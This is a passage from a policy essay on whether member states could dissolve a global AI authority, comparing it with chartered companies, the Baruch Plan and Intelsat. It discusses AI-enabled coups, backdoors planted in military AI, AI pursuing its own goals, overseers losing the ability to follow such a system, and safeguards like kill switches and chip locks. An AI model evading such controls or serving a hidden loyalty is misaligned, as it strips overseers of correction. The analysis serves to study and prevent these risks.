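2. Sole control of the most capable AI could give an authority more usable force than any coalition of states.
3. AI systems could do the authority's enforcement, and they might not resign or change sides as soldiers did.
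4. The authority might need no revenue from outside.

The historical cases broadly support the first premise, although principals with superior force often left a body in place for decades. But in those cases outsiders also supplied territory, and none of the other premises covers where an AI authority would get any. A defender can reply that a body with enough force can take territory and then tax it, as the East India Company did in Bengal. The argument then depends almost entirely on whether the authority would have superior force and whether its enforcers would keep obeying it.

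The idea that AI enforcers might obey indefinitely comes from writing on "lock-in", in which an institution or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed it in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates to October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The three argue that AGI would make it technically possible to record an institution's goals exactly and staff the institution with AI systems that would pursue those goals for millions of years. Digital copies could avoid the drift that human institutions undergo as people die and their successors read the rules differently.

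One scenario in "AGI and Lock-In", by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, closely resembles a global AI authority. Most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. The paper claims only that lasting control would then be feasible. It also starts from an institution that can already beat its opponents, whereas the argument for doubting that an authority could be removed has to show how it would become that strong. The paper therefore gives much stronger support to the premise about loyalty than to the premise about force.

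### More force than any coalition?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways AI could produce military power. By its calculation, a single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, so someone might build such a fleet quickly and in secret. An attacker could also hack an enemy's automated weapons and take command of them. An authority with the best hacking systems might then need no army of its own, provided its members had automated theirs.

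To stay in power, an authority that controls advanced AI would have to keep preventing states from building rival systems even after they had decided to ignore it, so it would need force it could use on their territory. Merely continuing to exist would take less force than conquest, since the authority would only have to protect its own buildings. The United Nations mission in Kosovo, for example, still has its offices, but it stopped governing once the ministries there stopped obeying it.

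Several members would have nuclear weapons. These would be hard to use against the authority's data centres, which would be on the attacking state's own land or another member's. They would be more useful for deterring the authority from attacking their owners. A few states could therefore probably resist being governed by force, but the other members would not have this protection.

AI that the members kept for themselves might help more of them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by roughly a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a state with a hundredth of the authority's computing power could match the authority's present model in a little over four years. The authority's lead would therefore shrink if it held AI at a fixed level, but could grow if it kept improving its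 own systems while forbidding its members to do the same research. Founders might prefer the second kind of monopoly because it promises more benefits, but it would also be harder for them to end.

### Enforcers who don't change sides

Anyone who seizes power needs other people to help, or at least not to resist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They write mainly about heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI projects, but an authority that ran the only frontier project would also have exclusive access, by design.

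Refusals to obey helped decide several of the older cases, including the Madras mutiny of 1809, and guaranteed pay and pensions helped the Crown take over the East India Company's officers in 1858. A government could not win over an AI system with a pension, and the system's loyalty would not have to fade with age. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a regime could save a copy of a model it trusted and keep replacing its AI workforce from that copy.

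As long as the authority needs people, though, its member states have power over it. Its engineers, technicians and guards would be citizens of those states, with families and savings there, much as the company's officers had theirs in England. Their governments could call them home or threaten to prosecute those who stayed, and the authority would be in no position to defy its members if its engineers might all resign at once.

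An automated force could also be risky for its commanders. Insiders might plant hidden instructions, and hackers might take control. Mutiny took weeks to spread through the Bengal army, regiment by regiment, but if every drone ran the same model, one person with the right access might turn the whole force against its commanders at once. Founders could try to keep such access for themselves, but other people would try to exploit any backdoor they left.

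In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because most humans would oppose them and so could not help control it. Directors who defied the authority's founders would be in the same position, which might deter them. But if they went ahead and the AI turned out to have its own goals, the founders would have to deal with the AI instead of the directors, which could be much worse.

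### Land, power and money

Today's frontier AI systems run in data centres that are on some state's territory and use huge amounts of electricity. A host government can cut the power or send in the police without needing advanced AI. This is the most solid objection to the argument for doubt, because it depends so little on what the authority's systems can do at first.

Members could weaken the authority by withdrawing the computers they host, but how much this helps them as a group depends on where the computers are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that nobody gains too much power. If ten members each host a tenth of the authority's computing power and three pull out, the authority keeps seventy per cent, which may still be far more than any state has. If one country hosts everything, its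 government can close the authority in a day, or keep the machines and run them itself, which would leave the authority's powers in the hands of one state. Stopping deliveries of new chips would avoid that risk but work slowly, because the chips already installed would go on running for years.

Money gives member states a weaker hold over the authority. An authority with the best AI could sell its services and might soon need no contributions from members. It would then be as vulnerable to a loss of sales as the Dutch East India Company was. States could forbid their citizens to pay the authority and freeze its bank accounts, but only if they could manage without its services. If hospitals, banks and armies had come to rely on its systems, a boycott might hurt the members before it hurt the authority.

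### Whether the members could judge it

Members would also have to notice that something had gone wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that delegation works today because a legislature or an electorate can monitor the body it empowers, assess its performance and take the power back. If the body were far more capable than its principals, it might understand them much better than they understood it.

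Rost considers a superintelligent AI that holds limited governing authority, tests it against six requirements, such as accountability and resistance to stress, and finds that it fails four. Rost thinks better institutional design might fix two of the failures: a mandate that keeps expanding, and an institution that breaks down under pressure. The other two are more fundamental. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the decisions that bound them, and they would be at the mercy of something permanently more capable than they are, however well it treated them. Rost also finds that checks that normally work independently would weaken together, because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee the system.

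An authority with human directors would have these problems in a milder form, at least until the directors could no longer follow their own systems' reasoning. One of Rost's conditions is useful even before then. It requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override or dissolve the arrangement, and that using this power not require abilities they lack. Institutions could meet this condition if they only had to switch off a power supply, but not if they had to rewrite the goals of a system that only the authority understands.

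### If AI improves quickly

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. It estimates that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and argues that overall research would speed up sharply once AI rivals human researchers. Other people expect energy, factories or slow experiments to hold progress back for much longer. Most objections to the argument for doubting that the authority could be removed depend on which view is right.

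Human staff would probably stop being a safeguard early, because an authority with very capable AI would have its systems take over the engineering. The members' own AI might be the next safeguard to fail. In a toy model from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an economy grows faster than exponentially, and its size at time *t* is exp(*t*²). A leader one unit of time ahead on the same curve has an economy exp(2*t* + 1) times as large. This ratio is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one unit and nearly 150 after two, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would stay at 2.7. The model is only an illustration, and real growth would hit physical limits, but it shows how a modest lead in AI could become overwhelming even if nobody stopped the members from growing.

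Nuclear weapons would lose much of their value if AI research produced a missile defence that worked, but nobody knows whether it would. Control of land would last longest, since power stations take time to build and are hard to hide. Even that could weaken if robots could guard and repair the authority's sites, or if the authority built new ones on the high seas or in space, outside any state's territory.

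Members would also have less time to act. After Acheson met with the generals, the United States needed two years to end the occupation of Japan, even though it commanded most of the troops. If technology were advancing ten times as fast as usual, two decades' worth of change would happen during two years of talks. A plan that suited the authority when negotiations began might be useless by the time everyone had signed.

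A narrow mandate is the one safeguard that rapid progress doesn't directly undermine, since a body permitted only to inspect gains no weapons when AI improves. But if an AI authority could do every job better than any human institution, Rost expects "structural and unrelenting" pressure to widen its mandate. States might hand over one task after another for good reasons. If progress is slow, however, all these objections could hold for many years, and the authority would look much like a well-equipped United Nations agency.

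### "States can master corporations"

Writers on AI in 2026 often cited the East India Company, usually as a warning about technology firms. In February the founder of the software company Zoho repeated the comparison, according to Business Today's *Bigger than nations* (2026). The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the East India Company, made the fullest case for the comparison in a New York Times essay in August.

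In the text that DT Next reprinted, Dalrymple concedes that today's technology firms, unlike the East India Company, have no standing armies. But he points out that Elon Musk's Starlink satellites carried Ukraine's front-line communications and helped to control its drones. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* reports that he still concludes "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. He thinks the instruments for doing so "still exist" but governments lack the nerve to use them.

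In a Bloomberg column published by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, agrees that Britain eventually broke the East India Company's power. But he emphasizes that by then the company had ruled much of India for a century, and Indians had "paid for it in blood and treasure". The company raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least one million people and perhaps ten million.

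In a passage quoted in *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026), Dalrymple argues that Parliament's efforts to rescue the East India Company in 1773 led to the Tea Act, which let the company undercut American merchants, and so to Britain's loss of thirteen colonies. That puts too much of the blame on one act, since the colonists had been resisting British taxes for eight years. But Dalrymple and Mukunda both show that the people harmed by the company's power could seldom end it. If removing a body takes eighty-five years, its removal does little for most of the people who lived under it.

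Dalrymple asks whether the American government can control American companies, and his conclusion fits that question. Congress can pass laws that bind an AI company, and courts and police can enforce them against its executives and property. Parliament had similar power over the directors in London, and the chartered company remained subject to the state even when its army was larger than the state's.

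A global authority would have no parliament above it. Only its member states could give it orders, and they would have to agree first, while being subject to its rule themselves. It would also have no outside competitor like the French, who competed with the Royal Niger Company.

Some member countries would keep more sovereign power than others. A country that hosted half of the authority's data centres could threaten to close them, and one that also had nuclear weapons could resist pressure to reopen them. A small country with neither would have only a vote and perhaps a right to leave. A few governments might therefore be able to remove the authority when the rest could not, and people in the other countries would have to hope that those few governments shared their reasons for wanting it gone.

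### An inspectorate, a licensing body and a single project

An inspectorate would visit data centres, test models and report its findings. States might act on its reports, but it could not stop anyone itself. The argument for doubting that an authority could be removed fails here, because inspecting other people's AI would not give the inspectorate control of it. A state can shut the inspectors out, as North Korea did when it expelled those of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2002 and 2009. The more likely problem is that one determined state could end inspections that everyone else wanted to continue. The main exception would be an inspectorate that secretly copied the models it examined, since it could then acquire capabilities its founders never meant it to have.

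A licensing body would decide who may train or run the most powerful AI systems. If it relied on national police and courts to enforce its decisions, it would be about as easy to disobey as the Allied Control Council in Germany, which could do little when one occupier withheld cooperation. It would be much stronger if AI chips contained locks that disabled them unless the body renewed its permission. It could then keep its members' AI systems weak by refusing to renew, and members would need strong systems to resist it. It could do this without an army or a highly capable AI of its own.

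States could escape the locks by breaking them or by making new chips without them. Most countries have no advanced chip factories, and building one takes years. Until then, a licensing body might be very hard to defy on AI even with no power over anything else. Its members could still arrest its staff and take over its offices, but whether that would help depends on who holds the keys to the locks and whether those people would surrender them.

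The argument for doubting that an authority could be removed applies in full only to a body that runs the sole frontier AI project. Such a body would have exclusive access to the best AI, a product that everyone wanted to buy, and strong reasons to automate its own work. But at first it would operate on its members' land and depend on human staff and electricity supplied by others, so a few host governments could quickly shut it down.

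The founders of a frontier AI project would have little reason to close it in its early years. It would presumably be doing what they had asked, and closing it would mean giving up its benefits and perhaps restarting an AI race among themselves. Parliament had similar reasons for rescuing the East India Company in 1773, and it could still close the company later because the company never became stronger than Britain. The founders could not count on staying stronger than their project, and they might not see clear evidence that they should close it until they had lost the ability to do so.

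## Terms for ending a global AI body

Founders who may later be unable to end an authority have good reason to agree on how it would end before they create it. The published drafts only partly cover this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large AI training runs, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes a project led by democratic governments that would build the most capable AI and have a monopoly on it.

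| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Interim, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first |
| Review | A conference every three years | The negotiation of final terms |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters | No provision |
| Dismissal of the head | Recall by the Executive Council | No provision |
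| Dissolution | No procedure in the articles on governance, revision and duration | No provision |

### A ban without an end date

Scher and colleagues want their ban to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as several years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, but their draft treaty has no procedure for deciding when states have met them. The United States and China could probably end the coalition together, because they are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which can amend the treaty by consensus. Other states can attend review conferences and recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them.

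The head of the technical body serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Council can recall a head early, but presumably only by consensus, so either country could block a dismissal. Reappointment also needs both countries, so neither could keep a head in office alone once the term ended. In an emergency, the head can change the limits on AI training immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft has no sunset clause for the body itself.

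A state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition that Scher and colleagues take from arms control treaties. During its year of notice, it must give up or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The remaining members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities after it left if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. Britain paid its chartered companies when it bought them out, whereas a state leaving under these terms would lose the use of this hardware.

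Small states would find it hardest to leave without giving up their chips. If the United States or China left and kept its chips, the other states could hardly take them without risking a major war. Powerful states have left treaties of unlimited duration before. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

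### Who could close the project

Forethought's project would have nine founding members. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight members would hold 15 per cent between them. The rest would go to other countries and to investors. Companies could own shares but not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, and major decisions would need two thirds.

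Closing the project isn't on the list of major decisions. If closure counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could close the project alone. If it counts as an amendment to the treaty, which is on the list, it would need two thirds of the vote. The nine founders would have 67 per cent if every share carried a vote, just enough to pass it. In either case, the other members could not close the project against American opposition.

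Leaders of all the founding members could also stop the project with kill switches in its data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Forethought includes the switches in case the American government tries to take over the data centres after the project has built AGI.

The draft does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline for final terms. If the interim rules continue, the United States keeps its majority and has little reason to settle. If the rules lapse, the project loses its legal basis while still holding the world's most capable AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that its authors do not currently plan to pursue, which may explain some of the gaps.

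### How Intelsat replaced its first treaty

The idea of an interim treaty comes from Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The United States secured a quick agreement on favourable terms by promising to negotiate new ones later.

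The United States kept the promise, which the interim agreement had backed by requiring the American government to convene the talks and Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives beforehand. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat gradually, finishing in 1979. Intelsat therefore shows that a dominant founder can agree in advance to give up control and then do so. But other countries had some leverage throughout, because the satellites were useless without ground stations on their territory.

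Members of an AI project might be unable to make it give up power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It might hand power back, but "that would be the project's choice". A deadline up to five years after AGI could then be far too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before rapid progress begins.

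Founders could tie the deadline to an earlier stage of AI development, but they would still need time to negotiate. Another proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed set thresholds, while governments drafted treaties. Intelsat's members took more than two years to agree on their final terms, and almost two more to bring them into force. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. If an AI authority is also created in a crisis, its founders will probably postpone the hard questions, so it would help to draft final terms beforehand.

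### The Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union rejected an earlier proposed global authority largely because it could not have controlled that authority. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned or managed every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and licensed and inspected the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect a state from punishment for breaking the rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the plan as a precedent for an organization that holds dangerous technology.

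The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto, because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority and use it to interfere in the Soviet economy. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, and states never set up the authority.

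Scher and colleagues avoid this objection by giving both the United States and China a veto, but this weakens inspections. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site requires consensus in the Executive Council, so either country could block one on its own territory. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services and on its right to act alone against a violator. A veto makes a state more likely to join because it can restrain the body, but it also lets that state keep the body in place when others want to end it.

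### How often international organizations end

Ordinary international organizations often end. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) studied more than 500 intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 and found that over a third had ceased to exist.

Her figures are a poor guide to a body that governs by force. Very few of these organizations had troops, and most relied on their members for money, so governments could usually end one if they stopped paying or attending. She also counts organizations that disappeared, but a body can lose its power and still exist, as the UN mission in Kosovo does. An AI inspectorate would be fairly similar to the organizations in her study, but an authority with its own income and the best AI would not.

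### Expiry dates and vetoes

If Scher and colleagues added a sunset clause to their treaty and kept its voting rules, either the United States or China could end the ban by refusing to renew it, or threaten to refuse to win concessions on something else. Letting the authority's individual powers expire at different times would be safer. Once the authority was stronger than its members, staff and suppliers could still know from an expiry date that they no longer had to obey, but the date could not stop those who carried on.

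Founders could use hardware to enforce the expiry. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would disable a departing state's chips if other countries stopped approving their use. Founders could put the same locks on the authority's own chips, so that they would shut down if the members did nothing. To keep operating, the authority would have to break the locks or make new chips. The locks could work for a while even if the authority had better AI than its members, though nobody has tested them against such an opponent.

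Under a reverse veto like Austria's, any member of an AI project could order a pause, because the others could not block it without that member's vote. This is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks but a poor rule for permanent closure, because a single member could destroy something all the others relied on. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for medium-sized training runs, which could not start unless both American and Chinese inspectors approved.

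A stronger authority could ignore the vote but would find a kill switch harder to ignore. The switches would have to cover every data centre, and they would not erase copies of a model stored elsewhere. Forethought would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. That would protect a model in storage, but the project has to decrypt the model to run it, and someone could copy it then.

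### Armed forces, payment and a successor

Members could keep command of any armed forces the authority used. Scher and colleagues would leave all sabotage, seizures and military strikes to the states, so their technical body would have no soldiers to turn against its founders. This is probably the most valuable safeguard because it helps keep the authority weaker than its members. Members of a project that runs the best AI would also have to control its automated weapons and hacking tools. Otherwise, commanding ordinary troops might be of little use. Forethought speculates that a superintelligent project could disarm every other military without bloodshed.

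Founders could also agree in advance on the price of closing the body, which the British government and the British South Africa Company failed to do. Forethought's project would sell shares to governments and companies, but the draft has no terms for buying them back. A fixed formula, such as returning investors' capital with interest, would give investors less reason to oppose closure. But an agreed price helps only while the body needs money or its investors still influence it, because a body that could earn or take whatever it wanted would have no need to accept the offer.

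A treaty that named a successor would settle who took over the authority's staff, records and computers. If the treaty named none, members might keep a body they distrusted because they could not agree on its replacement, as happened with four-power rights in Germany. An inspectorate could hand its work to national regulators. Transferring a frontier AI project would be much harder, because whoever received its models would also receive much of its power. If one government received them all, the members might only have replaced one body they could not remove with another. Destroying the models would avoid this, but the members would also lose their benefits.

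A stronger authority could refuse to hand anything over. A successor might still attract some of the authority's staff and the governments that hosted its data centres, provided the authority still depended on them.

### Would easy removal encourage cheating?

If members can easily end an authority, a state that plans to break the rules can wait for the authority to close, or work to close it. Scher and colleagues have a related reason for wanting barriers to withdrawal. If one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Even honest members might prepare secret AI projects if they expected the ban to end soon.

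Members could reduce this risk by taking powers back in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty gradually, starting with joint declarations and tracking AI chips, and adding binding limits later. Members could close the authority in the reverse order, ending its power to restrict AI development first, and tracking chips and inspecting data centres until they trusted each other enough to stop. Continued monitoring would make cheating easier to detect during the change. But a staged closure would also give an authority that wanted to resist more time to prepare, so members would have to start while they could still enforce the final stage.
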